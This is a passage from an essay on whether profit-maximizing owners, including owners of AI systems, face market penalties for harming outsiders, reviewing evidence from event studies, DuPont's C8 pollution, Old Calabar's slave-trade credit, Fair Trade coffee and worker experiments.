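Michael Jensen (2001) named the business version of the calculating view "enlightened value maximization". On this view, managers should look after the customers, workers and suppliers on whom the firm depends, and decide how much to spend on each by the effect on the firm's long-run value. By that standard, a manager who spent 3 a year to spare the village 8 would be making a mistake, unless the villagers could affect the firm's value.

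### Bargains a growth maximizer won't keep

Calculated honesty has limits even among trading partners. If everybody knows the year in which a laundry will close, its owner has no reason to be honest in that year, because she has no later sales to lose. Klein and Leffler point out that customers will pay in that year only for the quality they can check, which makes the year before effectively her last, and so on back to the present. Honesty can survive if nobody knows the date. But the same problem arises with a partner she will soon be able to do without, because their dealings will have a last year even if her business carries on for centuries.

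Price premiums also fail to keep sellers honest when a cheat can expand production enormously at almost no cost. Klein and Leffler calculate that at a 5% interest rate, a high enough premium will work as long as cheating doesn't let a firm increase its output more than twentyfold. Their extreme case is money, which costs so little to print that a private issuer could always gain by flooding the market. This is one reason governments usually supply it. Software is cheap to copy too, so an owner of AI systems may sometimes be in a similar position to a private issuer of money. In such a market, an owner whose honesty didn't depend on future sales could offer buyers something a growth maximizer couldn't, if buyers could recognize it.

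A growth maximizer will accept restraint when it helps her grow. Two laundries that pump from the same well can agree to take less so that it doesn't run dry, and both have a selfish reason to keep the agreement. But if the human-centered owner asks her to leave a spring for the village, he has to offer her something that adds more to her growth than the spring would. He must also raise his offer whenever she finds a new use for the water.

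An agent that values consumption itself, like Carlsmith's locusts, would refuse even the agreement about the well. It would not see draining the well as a waste, so the agreement would take away something it wanted. Carlsmith compares cooperating with such an agent to cooperating with a leopard.

Such an agent could still have an excellent reputation. It could pay every supplier on time and deliver what it promised, while declining any contract that required it to consume less. Its reliability would even help it buy fuel on good terms.

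Carlsmith says the classic answer is to stop such agents from arising or becoming too powerful, but he finds the degree of control this might require frightening. Christiano thought that strong scruples about how to acquire resources would probably be a handicap, unless the majority could agree to crush anyone who lacked them. Both remedies rely on force, whereas a trust premium would rely on better terms. To protect the village this way, people with leverage would have to use it against an owner who had always treated them well.

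## Evidence on firms and traders that harm people outside the deal

The first premise of the growth maximizer's case is that partners set their terms only by how a company treats them. If that is true, a company caught cheating its customers should lose business, while one caught poisoning a river should only have to pay its fine. Economists have tested this prediction against share prices since the 1980s. The results mostly favor the growth maximizer, though they come from a narrow range of companies and offenses.

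### From a share price to a reputation

A company's share price reflects what investors expect the company to earn. If they think customers are about to leave or banks are about to charge it more interest, they will pay less for its shares, often within hours of the news. An event study measures that fall. The researcher works out how the share normally moves, usually from about a year of daily prices before the news. The expected return on any day is α + β*R*, where *R* is the return on the market as a whole, β is how strongly the share follows the market, and α is the share's usual return on a day when the market is flat. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected return.

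A hypothetical laundry company is worth $100 million on the stock exchange, with an α of zero and a β of 1.2. A regulator announces that the company has been overcharging hotels. In the three days around the announcement, the market falls 0.5%, so the company's shares would normally have fallen 0.6%, but they fall 5.6%. The abnormal return is −5%, a loss of $5 million. The regulator has fined the company $500,000 and ordered it to repay the hotels $1 million. Subtracting these direct costs leaves $3.5 million as the estimate of its *reputational loss*, the value a firm loses because counterparties offer it worse terms.

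The researcher doesn't observe the worse terms in this procedure. The $3.5 million is what remains after subtraction, so it includes anything else the researcher forgot to subtract. If the company has to stop overcharging, and investors had valued those extra profits at $1 million, the true reputational loss is only $2.5 million. Legal fees and closer inspections inflate the remainder too. The remainder can also be too small, because investors who suspected the overcharging would have marked the shares down before the announcement. And the share price after three days reflects investors' forecast of what hotels and banks will do, which could be wrong.

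When a company has exaggerated its profits, its shares are overpriced and would fall once the truth came out, even if every customer stayed. Estimates of reputational loss must also exclude this fall. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) does so, and finds that the remaining reputational loss was more than two and a half times the overpricing and more than seven and a half times the legal penalty. Karpoff's 2012 survey, *Does Reputation Work to Discipline Corporate Misconduct?*, attributes about two thirds of the value lost in such cases to reputation and about 9% to legal penalties. The cases came from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets. False accounts deceive a company's counterparties, the investors and lenders who rely on them, and the reputational losses suggest that these counterparties mind being deceived.

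### What polluters lose

The same survey reports that legal and cleanup costs account for the losses that follow environmental violations. *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Lott, Karpoff and Rankine, 1999) had explained why with an example much like the two laundries. If an electroplating company dumps toxic chemicals into a storm sewer, fishermen downstream suffer, but its customers' plating is as good as before.

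They also set out the opposing view. A waste company with a record of breaking the rules may struggle to find a town that will accept its next incinerator. Customers of a firm that falsified its pollution records may wonder whether it also falsified its quality tests. Some people may simply not want to deal with a polluter.

To find out which view was right, they gathered 283 violations by listed American companies from 1980 to 1991, all reported in *The Wall Street Journal*. In one, a Kerr-McGee storage tank burst and spread radioactive gas over part of eastern Oklahoma. Companies' shares fell by an average of 1.58% more than expected when the first report contained only an allegation, and by 1.92% more when it announced a charge or a lawsuit. On average, shareholders lost no more than the amount of the legal penalties.

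Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) reached the same conclusion with a larger sample in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*. According to a summary of the same title by the asset manager Mirova, they studied 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, and had figures for the fines in 148 of them. Two-day abnormal returns averaged -1.69% after an allegation and -1.58% after a formal charge. The average fine or damage award was $13.2 million, and the average cleanup and compliance cost was $93.6 million, both in 2000 dollars. These penalties averaged 2.26% of a company's market value, whereas the average loss of share value was 0.62%.

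Shareholders lost less than their company had to pay. One likely reason is that some cases reached the newspaper only when the company settled, after investors had been expecting the bill for months. Without those cases, reputation accounted for about 20.5% of the lost share value, but a reputational loss of that size could easily have arisen by chance. Companies that later paid larger fines lost more share value. Neither the type of harm nor who brought the case made a difference.

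*Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the analysis of the old cases, confirmed the results, and then applied the method to newer ones. Share prices fell less in the newer cases, and the reputational part of the fall was again too small, on average, to distinguish from zero. These results don't show that public concern about the environment has made partners less forgiving since the old cases.

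Newspapers pick out the more dramatic cases, which if anything should exaggerate the damage to reputations. The restriction to listed companies is a more serious limitation. While collecting cases for *Environmental violations, optimal deterrence, and reputational costs*, Wehrly noticed that the polluter was often a town or another public body. He had to leave these out because they have no share price, and the method excludes private companies for the same reason. A family laundry whose customers live near the river might lose more from polluting it than a chemical company whose customers live in other states.

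Subtracting the fine also assumes that fines and reputations are separate. Iacobucci (2014), in *On the Interaction between Legal and Reputational Sanctions*, argues that they are not, because people judge a wrongdoer partly by the penalty he could expect. On this reasoning, an owner who dumps waste despite the threat of a ruinous fine looks reckless, and a hotel might wonder what else she would risk. If no law forbids the dumping, the hotel learns much less about her from it. This applies to the first laundry's owner, since no law requires her to filter her water. The companies in these studies were accused of breaking the law, and if their partners hardly reacted even to that, her partners have less reason to react to what she does.

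### Forty British announcements

News of an American case usually comes out in stages. A newspaper reports a rumor, the regulator opens an investigation, the company settles, and then its investors sue. A researcher has to guess how much of the loss to attribute to each piece of news. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo 2015, published in a journal in 2017) avoids most of this guesswork by using British cases. Until early 2011, the Financial Services Authority (FSA) and the London Stock Exchange normally investigated companies in private, then announced the offense, the fine and any compensation together at the end. British investors hardly ever sue over such offenses, so there was no need to predict the cost of later lawsuits.

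The two bodies published 341 enforcement cases between 2001 and January 2011. Armour and colleagues kept the 83 that involved listed companies or their subsidiaries, then removed any case in which something else could have moved the share price. They dropped 28 cases because the news had come out early, seven because the announcement did not say how much compensation the company would pay, three because the company had changed owners during the investigation, and five because other news was in the papers at about the same time. That left 40 cases, 29 of them involving financial companies.

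In 26 of the 40 cases, the company had wronged its own customers or investors, for instance by selling unsuitable mortgage policies or keeping bad news from shareholders. In the other 14, it had harmed people who did not trade with it, or had failed in a duty that protects the public, such as checking clients for money laundering. The figures below are averages, as percentages of the company's market value.

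| | Customers or investors harmed | Third parties harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 26 | 14 |
| Abnormal return over three days | −2.62% | +0.24% |
| Fine | 0.13% | 0.19% |
| Compensation | 0.18% | 0 |
| Return after subtracting these payments | −2.31% | +0.43% |

Across all 40 cases, the reputational loss was 1.41% of market value. Armour and colleagues put this at nearly nine times the fines. In their tables, it is only about five times the fines and compensation combined, a better comparison because a company has to pay both. The 2009 claim in *The Times* that firms treated the FSA's fines as "just another cost of doing business" was quite wrong for companies that cheated their customers, but it fairly described what happened to the others.

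The two gains in the right-hand column are small enough to be due to chance. In an earlier version of the paper, Armour and colleagues called the effect of harming third parties "weakly positive", but they later concluded there was none. They suggest that investors may have been relieved to learn that the company had not cheated its customers.

They also checked whether the left-hand column measured lost profits rather than lost trust. A company that has to stop selling unsuitable policies will earn less even if everyone still trusts it, whereas failing to protect customers' data does not bring in money in the same way. But the companies whose misconduct had clearly been profitable lost no more, beyond their payments, than the others. Adjusting for a company's size, its industry, the amount it paid and whether the announcement came after the start of the financial crisis roughly halved the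 gap between the two columns, from 2.8 percentage points to 1.5, but did not eliminate it.

Armour and colleagues also tested a larger sample of 80 cases, which restored most of those they had discarded. Shares fell 1.32% in cases where customers or investors were harmed and rose 0.12% in cases where third parties were.

But fourteen cases is a small sample, and they varied so much that the true average effect of harming third parties, after subtracting the fines, could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of about 1.8% to a gain of about 2.7%. A loss of 1.8% would be more than nine times the average fine in that group. The British data show fairly convincingly that investors expect worse consequences for a company when it wrongs its own customers than when it harms third parties, but they don't show that harming third parties costs the company nothing.

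A bigger problem with applying this to the village is the kind of offense involved. Half of the 14 companies had failed to report share trades to the regulator properly, which would be unlikely to outrage a bank's customers, however much they cared about other people. In another case, Deutsche Bank traded in shares of the truck maker Scania while running a sale of them, which moved the price and hid the true demand from possible buyers. Those buyers were third parties, but investors in truck makers are rarely powerless.

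Some of the customers were probably weaker. A household with an unsuitable mortgage policy can do very little to a bank the size of Lloyds, whose subsidiary Abbey Life paid £140 million in compensation for selling such policies. But other households that read the news can move their savings for fear of the same treatment, so cheated customers get some protection from their similarity to the firm's future customers. A polluted village has less of this protection, because a hotel manager who reads that her laundry caused the pollution doesn't expect to be harmed herself.

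All of these studies are also limited because they compare a company with itself a few days earlier, whereas an exclusive premium is a difference between two owners. If the hotel had assumed for years that the first laundry dirtied the river, it might already have been paying its owner less, and an official announcement would not change what it paid. This probably does not explain much of the American result, since polluters' shares fell when the news came out. Investors were learning something new, and they seem to have priced in little beyond the fine.

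### Bad press without worse terms

Some research does find that pollution damages companies' reputations in the press. *Corporate pollution and reputational exposure* (Chortareas, Kou and Ventouri, 2024) compared toxic emissions with reputation ratings for 745 American companies from 2007 to 2019. Companies that released more chemicals had worse ratings, especially where residents believed that the climate was changing. The ratings came from RepRisk, a data company that tracks negative news and public attention. This is good evidence that people notice pollution, but a bank may know about a borrower's bad press and still lend to it at the same rate.

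Companies behave as though bad press matters. In *Reputation-Building Actions After Corporate Social Irresponsibility*, Cai, Raghunandan and colleagues sorted 21,932 press releases that companies had issued before and after major violations of environmental, labor and consumer safety law. After exposure, companies did more to improve their reputations, but usually in ways that didn't benefit the people affected by the violation. A laundry trying to repair its name this way might pay for a music festival in the town where the hotels are, while the village still had dirty water.

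Flammer (2013) studied good news as well as bad, and drew partly on Jones's theory that treating stakeholders well can give a company an advantage. She found that share prices rose when companies announced environmental initiatives, such as a recycling program. This is the most encouraging result for the human-centered owner, because it suggests investors expect some kinds of care to be profitable. But companies choose which initiatives to announce, and a recycling program that saves on materials would also appeal to a growth maximizer, since it involves no values tax.

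Customers and workers might still make up the difference by accepting worse terms from an owner who protects outsiders. Researchers have tested this more directly with prices and wages.

### DuPont and the water at Parkersburg

DuPont used a chemical called C8 to make Teflon at its plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia, and C8 from the plant got into drinking water along the Ohio River. By 1984 the company knew C8 had reached local taps, but kept using it for many years. The public began to learn of this after a cattle farmer whose cows were dying sued in 1999 and his lawyer obtained the company's files. Scientists later found a probable link between C8 and several diseases, including kidney cancer.

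Shapira and Zingales (2017), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, used internal documents from the lawsuits to work out why DuPont, one of America's most respected companies, had polluted. They argue that it was a rational decision, even though it eventually cost the company around a billion dollars. DuPont knew of the danger, and they rule out bad governance as the explanation. With a reasonable guess at the chance of getting caught, polluting was the better choice for the company, even though preventing the pollution would have cost less than the damage to people's health.

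A long delay greatly reduces the weight of a future bill in a calculation like this. The first laundry's owner, for example, might have to choose between spending $100,000 today on equipment that keeps a chemical out of the river and going without it, at the risk of a $1 million bill in twenty years. If she can earn 8% a year on her money, that bill is equivalent to about $215,000 today, so she will go without the equipment if she thinks the chance of ever having to pay is below about 47%. A growth maximizer who did this calculation and ended up paying the $1 million would not have made a mistake, just as a person who insures a house has not made a mistake if it never burns down.

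Legal liability, regulation and reputation all failed to stop DuPont, and Shapira and Zingales attribute this partly to the company's control over the information. For most of the period, DuPont's partners could not have punished the harm because they did not know about it, so the case is not a clean test of whether partners care about outsiders.

But it does suggest why harming outsiders can be safer than cheating partners. A hotel can see the stains when its sheets come back dirty, but the people around Parkersburg could not taste the C8 in their water, and DuPont had the test results. Some of them also worked at the plant, which made them both counterparties and outsiders, and a good job there may have made them slower to complain about the water.

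The largest payment came in 2017, when DuPont and Chemours, a company it had spun off, agreed to pay about $671 million to settle some 3,550 lawsuits. The law did give the residents leverage, but only decades after the pollution began.

### Trust at Old Calabar

In the eighteenth century, British ships carried many enslaved Africans to the Americas from Old Calabar, a port in what is now southeastern Nigeria. The trade ran on credit. Ship captains advanced cloth, metal and other goods to local merchants, who used them to buy captives inland, which could take months. The traders called goods advanced this way "trust".

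A merchant could have kept the goods, and the captain had no court in which to sue him. Paul Lovejoy and David Richardson (1999) explain in *Trust, Pawnship, and Atlantic History* that the merchant therefore left people with the captain as pawns, often members of his own family or household. The captain returned the pawns if the merchant delivered the captives he had promised, and could otherwise carry the pawns off as slaves. Pawns served the same purpose as the collateral in Klein and Leffler's theory, such as the boiler that a laundry cannot resell. Leading merchants also belonged to a society called Ekpe, which could punish people for not paying their debts.

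This was a very pure form of instrumental cooperation, in which the merchants promised to deliver human beings. Greater trust between captains and merchants made things worse for the people inland, because a captain who expected repayment could advance more goods, and a merchant with more goods could buy more captives. A merchant who thought it wrong to sell people could not have earned a premium for his scruples in this market, and acting on them would have cost him his whole business.

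The case shows that cruelty to outsiders, even on an enormous scale, need not scare off partners who have some other reason to feel safe. It has no share prices, so nobody can use it to measure a trust premium, and the pawns show that the traders' trust in one another had limits.

Whether people stayed free sometimes depended on their leverage. In 1767 British captains helped one group of Old Calabar merchants ambush another, and two members of the defeated Robin John family ended up as slaves in the Americas. They eventually reached Bristol, got free with help from a merchant who had traded with their family, and sailed home. The captives whom the Robin Johns had sold over the years had no trading partner in Bristol who could help them.

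## Buyers and workers who pay to protect outsiders

The ship captains at Old Calabar did not care what happened to the captives they bought, but a hotel manager and her guests might care a great deal about the village downstream from her laundry. If enough customers pay more, or enough workers accept lower pay, to protect people they will never meet, the growth maximizer is wrong to think that the terms she gets depend only on how she treats her partners.

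In *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015) used a laboratory market to test whether people would pay to protect an outsider. Sellers could offer a cheap product that cost a third person money, or a harmless version that cost more to make. The third person had no say in the trade. In Switzerland, many buyers paid extra for the harmless version, and they kept doing so when more sellers competed. Buyers in China chose the harmful version more often, although outside the market people there showed as much concern for others as the Swiss did. In both countries, people were less considerate as buyers than when they made a similar choice individually, outside the market.

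FORRT's *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat these results, and it succeeded. That 2019 follow-up also showed that buyers and sellers behaved only slightly differently when the harm was spread across many people instead of falling on a few. This is good news for the village, where dirty water might make several hundred people mildly ill but nobody very ill. But people in a laboratory know that researchers are watching them, so a shop is a better place to test their generosity.

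### A dollar more for coffee

Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira (2015), in *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade*, ran such a test in 26 New England stores of an American grocery chain. Fair Trade certification guarantees coffee farmers a minimum price, or a bonus on top of the market price when the market price is above that minimum. The farmers are almost outsiders. They sell to the importer, but shoppers never deal with them, and a single small farm has no leverage over a supermarket.

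The two best-selling bulk coffees in these stores were already Fair Trade, though few customers would have noticed. For four weeks, their bins carried a two-inch Fair Trade label, and for another four weeks, a label of the same size and color with only the supplier's brand name. Half the stores had the labels in the opposite order. Sales were about 10% higher with the Fair Trade label, at the same price.

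In a second experiment, the stores raised the price of both coffees by a dollar a pound and put up a sign linking the increase to Fair Trade. Sales of the French Roast rose by about 2% when its price went from $11.99 to $12.99. Judging by past promotions, such an increase would ordinarily have cut its sales by about a third. The estimate is imprecise, and the true effect could have been a fall of up to 13%, but that would still be much smaller than usual. Sales of the other coffee, a cheaper blend, fell by 30% when its price went from $10.99 to $11.99. Some of its buyers seem to have switched to the only other bulk coffee at $10.99.

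Shoppers who bought the French Roast would pay an extra dollar for the farmers, but those who bought the blend would not, although more than half of American coffee buyers in an earlier survey had said they would. At the stores' usual volumes, the extra dollar would bring in about $22 more a week per store on the French Roast and about $24 less on the blend.

A growth maximizer who owned these stores would label both coffees and raise the price of only the French Roast. She could profit from this, because the Fair Trade bonus at the time was 20 cents a pound and her customers had just shown they would pay an extra dollar. But the chain had not been charging extra for Fair Trade coffee before the experiment, and many other American coffee sellers didn't either.

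### What shoppers do after a scandal

Shoppers see a label when they choose a product, but they may never hear about a company's misconduct, or may have forgotten it by the time they shop. Christensen, De George and colleagues compared weekly sales of brands in about 50,000 American stores before and after news of social misconduct, such as human rights abuses, by the companies behind them. Their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *On Corporate Social Issues, U.S. Consumers Do Not Put Their Money Where ...* (2023), reports no consistent change in sales after 2,439 severe incidents between 2012 and 2019. They found a clear drop, of 5.8% over the following four weeks, only for the 76 incidents with unusually heavy and hostile coverage.

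Houston, Lin, Shan and Shen found a much stronger reaction in *How does ESG shape consumption* (ESG means environmental, social and governance issues). They used the shopping records of 40,000 to 60,000 American households to compare products of companies hit by negative ESG events with unaffected products bought by the same household. According to Chicago Booth, the business school that keeps the shopping data, the study covered more than 1,600 events, and sales fell by 5–10% for at least six months. Houston and colleagues found the strongest reactions in counties that lean Democratic and among wealthy millennials, and the weakest among equally wealthy baby boomers.

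These estimates are far apart. A drop of 5.8% for four weeks is less than half a percent of a year's sales, while a drop of 5–10% for six months is 2.5–5%. Meier, Servaes and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Care About ESG?*, suggest why their results also differ from those of Christensen and colleagues. The typical company in the earlier sample was small, private and foreign, and shoppers can't punish a company if they don't know which products it makes. Meier and colleagues looked only at companies listed in the United States, where bad news tends to concern large, familiar firms, and they counted environmental incidents as well as social ones.

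In their data, sales fell in the months after bad news but not in the months before, which makes it less likely that the companies were already losing customers for some other reason. Fewer stores sold any of the product, and those that still did sold less of it.

Suppose the first laundry washes clothes for the public, takes in $100,000 a year, and loses 40 cents of profit for every dollar of lost sales, since it saves the rest on soap and wages. If a newspaper reports that it dirties the river, the laundry would lose about $180 in profit by the smaller estimate, or $1,000 to $2,000 over six months by the larger one. The filter costs $3,000 a year, so even by the larger estimate it would have to prevent more than one such report a year to pay for itself. Losses as small as the lower estimate would be hard to detect in a share price, which may be one reason the studies of polluters found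 so little loss beyond the fine.

A lasting good reputation seems to be worth more than avoiding one scandal. Meier and colleagues compared similar products in the same county and year, and found that a company's sales were 10.6% higher in the year after its environmental and social rating had risen by one standard deviation, a fairly large improvement. If a filter raised the laundry's sales by that much, it would add $10,600 in sales and $4,240 in profit, which is more than the filter costs, so the growth maximizer would buy one too.

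Her extra profit might not last. Meier and colleagues also found that a company sells less in a county where its rivals have good ratings. If both laundries install filters, neither has the better reputation, and customers go back to choosing on price and how well their shirts are cleaned.

### Workers who ask for less

Burbano tested whether people would accept lower pay from a generous employer. In *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (2016), she posed as a company hiring on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for small payments. She asked workers which payments, from nothing to 30 cents, they would accept for a one-minute task. The company then picked a payment at random, and only those who had agreed to that amount could do the task, so workers had nothing to gain by asking for more than they would accept.

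Workers who had first read about the company's gifts to charity asked for 14.0 cents on average, while the rest of the 434 workers asked for 15.8. Chance could fairly easily produce a gap of that size, but the result was much clearer among workers with perfect records, who normally demanded more than other workers but gave up most of the difference after reading about the gifts. In a second experiment, with a real start-up company and larger jobs, workers who learned of the employer's social responsibility bid 44% less for the same work.

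Burbano also surveyed the workers afterwards, and their answers suggested that they took the gifts as a sign that the company would treat *them* fairly. If that was their reason, they gave up part of the pay to protect themselves, and a purely selfish worker might make the same choice.

Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019), in *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, started a data-entry company. They advertised for staff in 12 American cities, at wages between $11 and $15 an hour, and described the company's social purpose to only some of the applicants. The description raised applications by about 25%, as much as a 36% pay rise would have. The people it attracted also worked faster and more accurately, so each unit of work cost the company roughly 25% less.

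In *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, List and Momeni (2020) employed more than 1,500 people and found that social responsibility increased misconduct, with 24% more employees acting against the firm. Perhaps some people feel that a good cause entitles them to cheat a little.

The favorable results pose little problem for the growth maximizer. Hedblom and colleagues calculate that a company with more than 411 data-entry workers would profit from spending $1 million a year on social programs, through better recruits alone. An owner who cared only about growth would therefore spend the money. She could also choose the program that appealed most to applicants, such as a gift to a children's hospital, and do nothing about the river.

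### The foam and the solvent

The growth maximizer can admit that some buyers and workers care about outsiders and still keep most of her argument. She has to protect outsiders only where a buyer or worker notices and pays enough to cover the cost.

Suppose the laundry's waste water contains white foam and a colorless solvent. Of the filter's $3,000 annual cost, $1,000 goes to removing the foam and $2,000 to removing the solvent. The hotel's guests worry about the village but judge the water by looking at it. To please them, the hotel pays an extra $1,500 a year to a laundry that leaves the river looking clean.

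| | Growth maximizer | Human-centered owner |
|---|---|---|
| Extra payment from the hotel | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Cost of removing foam | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Cost of removing solvent | – | $2,000 |
| Gain or loss | +$500 | −$1,500 |

He is now $2,000 a year behind her. If the guests had not cared, she would have removed nothing and he would be $3,000 behind. He gets no exclusive premium from their concern, but it still helps him because his rival now pays to do some of what he would have done anyway. It helps the villagers too, but perhaps not much. If the solvent causes $7,000 of the $8,000 in yearly harm, the guests' concern has reduced the harm by one eighth.

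The guests can't tell whether the laundry uses the solvent. Economists call this a credence attribute, a quality that buyers can't check even after using the product. A guest who sleeps in the hotel's sheets finds out whether they are clean, but not what the laundry put in the river. Independent inspectors can solve the problem for any particular chemical. If they tested for the solvent and the hotel paid another $2,500 for a passing grade, the growth maximizer would remove the solvent too. But she could also switch to a new one that the inspectors don't test for. DuPont, after all, knew more about C8 than anyone who might have punished the company for it.

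She also has some control over what buyers notice. Meier and colleagues found that advertising mostly made shoppers more aware of a company's strengths, while shoppers reacted to its failings only when the media covered them. A laundry can advertise its foam filter without mentioning the solvent.

### Whom buyers remember

Buyers can protect only those they think about. Hainmueller and colleagues cite a study of American tuna sales, which found that tuna's share of the market for canned seafood and meat rose after "dolphin-safe" labels appeared in 1990. Dolphins have no money or votes, so these customers were using their leverage on behalf of outsiders. A label to protect a less appealing animal would probably have come later.

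Distance seems to matter less to shoppers than attention does. Christensen and colleagues found that American shoppers gave about the same weight to misconduct abroad as to misconduct at home. Meier and colleagues studied undamaged counties near a major natural or environmental disaster. Shoppers there became more sensitive to companies' environmental and social ratings, but where the cause was being nearby or seeing the news, the effect gradually wore off. A village that relied on such shoppers would lose protection as the effect faded.

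Many buyers are also companies, and they may care about outsiders only as much as their own customers do. A growth maximizer who owned the hotel would pay the laundry extra for a clean river as long as her guests paid her extra for it. If the laundry's main customer were an automated factory that sent it filters and dust cloths, there might be no guests to please. A growth maximizer who owned the factory would tell her AI purchasing agent to find the cheapest laundry that got the cloths clean, and an obedient agent would ignore the village.

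AI agents could also make human buyers more effective. Christensen and colleagues think that shoppers react weakly partly because they can't keep track of thousands of incidents a year while deciding which soap to buy. Meier and colleagues mention phone apps that let a shopper scan a barcode and look up the manufacturer's record. An AI agent that bought groceries for someone who cared about such incidents could look up every item, read the inspectors' reports, and remember a scandal for ten years. This would expose some hidden harms to the market and raise the cost of ignoring them, but it would affect only the spending of people who give their agents such instructions.

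### When people do less of the buying and the work

That part could shrink if AI systems take over most paid work, because people who own no AI systems may then have less to spend. More of the laundry's business would come from companies that serve other companies.

Suppose half of the laundry's human customers will pay 4% more if it protects the river, while customers that are growth maximizers or their purchasing agents will pay nothing extra. The filter costs 1% of the laundry's total sales, and the extra income is 2% of its sales to humans.

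| Human share of sales | Extra income from the filter | Left after paying for it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0% | +1.0% |
| 75% | 1.5% | +0.5% |
| 50% | 1.0% | 0 |
| 25% | 0.5% | −0.5% |
| 10% | 0.2% | −0.8% |

As long as people account for more than half of sales, both owners install the filter and their businesses grow equally fast. Below half, the growth maximizer switches hers off. The human-centered owner keeps his running because he still cares about the village, which slows his growth. When people account for 10% of sales, he gives up 0.8% of his sales every year.

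Protection would fade more gradually in a business like coffee, because each pound can have its own label. If human buyers shrank to a tenth of the market, a store could still profit from selling Fair Trade coffee to those who wanted it, and the farmers who grew it would still get their bonus. The laundry can't keep the river clean for only some of its customers. Even if human spending stayed the same while the rest of the economy grew, the laundry would have far more water to filter and no more money from people who cared.

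People might also become less willing to pay as they become poorer. In a laboratory market, Bartling, Valero and Weber gave some consumers higher incomes than others, and the higher incomes caused them to spend a larger share on socially responsible products. Meier and colleagues likewise found stronger reactions to ratings in richer counties. If falling incomes cut the share of willing customers in the laundry example from a half to a quarter, the filter would only just pay for itself even if every customer were human. The same evidence offers some hope that people might spend more of their money on protecting others if they received a generous share of what AI systems earn.

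The premium from workers also depends on how many there are. If 411 workers are just enough to justify a $1 million social program, each saves the company about $2,430 a year by accepting lower pay. A company with 2,000 data-entry workers would save about $4.9 million. If AI systems replaced nine tenths of them, the remaining 200 would save it about $490,000, less than the program's cost, and a growth maximizer would cancel the program. Software can do data entry, and a company's charitable giving doesn't reduce what it pays for software.

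The last people to leave may be those the company finds hardest to replace. In Burbano's study, the best workers responded most strongly to the employer's good deeds. A few engineers who cared about the village might therefore still persuade a growth maximizer to run the filter. But they would have to know about the solvent, and she would stop listening to them once AI systems could do their jobs.

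## Whether kindness to the powerless shows that a partner is reliable

Even a hotel manager who cares only about her sheets has a reason to reward kindness to the powerless if that kindness reveals character. It does so only if people who protect outsiders are more honest with their partners than other people are, and if dishonest people find the pretense not worth keeping up.

### What a filter can tell a hotel

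Economists and biologists would call the filter a costly signal. The manager learns little from a laundry owner's smile, because cheats can smile as easily as honest people. A signal is informative only if it is harder for an unreliable person to send than for a reliable one, and if the reward makes sending it worthwhile only for the reliable person. Biologists explain the peacock's tail this way, since a sickly bird finds it harder to grow one.

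The filter costs every owner the same. But the human-centered owner would install one for no reward, because he wants the village to have clean water, whereas the growth maximizer would need a reward of more than $3,000 a year. As long as the reward is smaller than that, only owners who care have filters.

Suppose a laundry that cheats costs a hotel $20,000 a year, and that 10% of laundries without filters cheat but none with filters do. The hotel manager expects to lose $2,000 a year by hiring a laundry without a filter, so she will pay up to $2,000 a year more for one that has it. A growth maximizer who installed a filter to earn this premium would still lose $1,000 a year, so she doesn't install one. Only the human-centered owner earns the premium, but that owner still makes $1,000 a year less than the growth maximizer.

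If 20% of the laundries without filters cheated, a filter would be worth $4,000 to the hotel, and growth maximizers would start buying filters. Some of these buyers would cheat, so a filter would become a weaker sign of honesty, and the premium would fall until buying one was no longer profitable for growth maximizers.

| Unfiltered laundries that cheat | Premium for a filter | Left after paying for it |
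|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1,000 | −$2,000 |
| 10% | $2,000 | −$1,000 |
| 15% | $3,000 | 0 |
| 20% at first | $4,000, falling to $3,000 | 0 once others have copied |

Signaling reliability through kindness to the powerless can bring a caring owner level with a growth maximizer, but it can't keep the owner ahead, because the maximizer would copy any signal that did.

The example simplifies a model from Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus (2012), in *Charity as a substitute for reputation*. Their sellers can promise a donation *d* with each sale. A charitable seller gets back a fraction *θ* of the donation in satisfaction, so giving costs him only (1 − *θ*)*d*. A working product is worth *v* to the buyer, a fraction *α* of the sellers who don't give are opportunists who will skimp on quality, and a skimped product fails with probability *γ*. Buyers will then pay *γαv* more for a product from a seller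 who gives, and only charitable sellers will give if

(1 − *θ*)*d* < *γαv* < *d*.

The right-hand side means the premium must not cover the cost of the donation. Elfenbein and colleagues also note that nobody will give if buyers see no connection between charity and quality. A hotel manager who doesn't see filters as a sign of anything won't pay for one, however honest their owners are.

### Helpers and punishers

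In *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness*, Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) tested whether people trust those who stand up for strangers, and whether that trust is justified. They recruited about 1,200 pairs on Mechanical Turk. In the first stage of the game, one player could share money with a recipient who could not return the favor. Another player, who was not affected by that choice, could pay to punish anyone who refused to share.

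In the second stage, a newcomer learned what one of these players had done and decided how much money to send that player. The experimenters tripled whatever the newcomer sent, and the player then chose how much to give back. The table compares players who had punished or helped with those who had not. It shows how much more money the first group received and returned, in percentage points.

| What the player had done | Extra money sent | Extra money returned |
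|---|---|---|
| Punished, with no chance to help | 16 | 8 |
| Punished, with a chance to help | 4 | None |
| Helped, with no chance to punish | 39 | 25 |
| Helped, with a chance to punish | 37 | 22 |

People who had treated a stranger well were more trustworthy, and others trusted them more. The stranger was in much the same position as the villagers, so this is some of the best evidence for the human-centered owner. Helping was also a clearer sign of trustworthiness than punishing. *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners in an experimental game* similarly found that people preferred helpful partners more strongly than punishing ones.

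A selfish player could still have profited by helping and then keeping everything. For every dollar the newcomer had, a helper received 39 cents more than a player who had not helped, and tripling made this $1.17, so the strategy was profitable if helping cost less than that. For punishing, the limit was 48 cents. Too few players did this to make the signal unreliable. Jordan and colleagues suggest that people bring habits from daily life into such games, including habits formed where cheats get caught. A growth maximizer would be more likely to notice that the game ended after one round.

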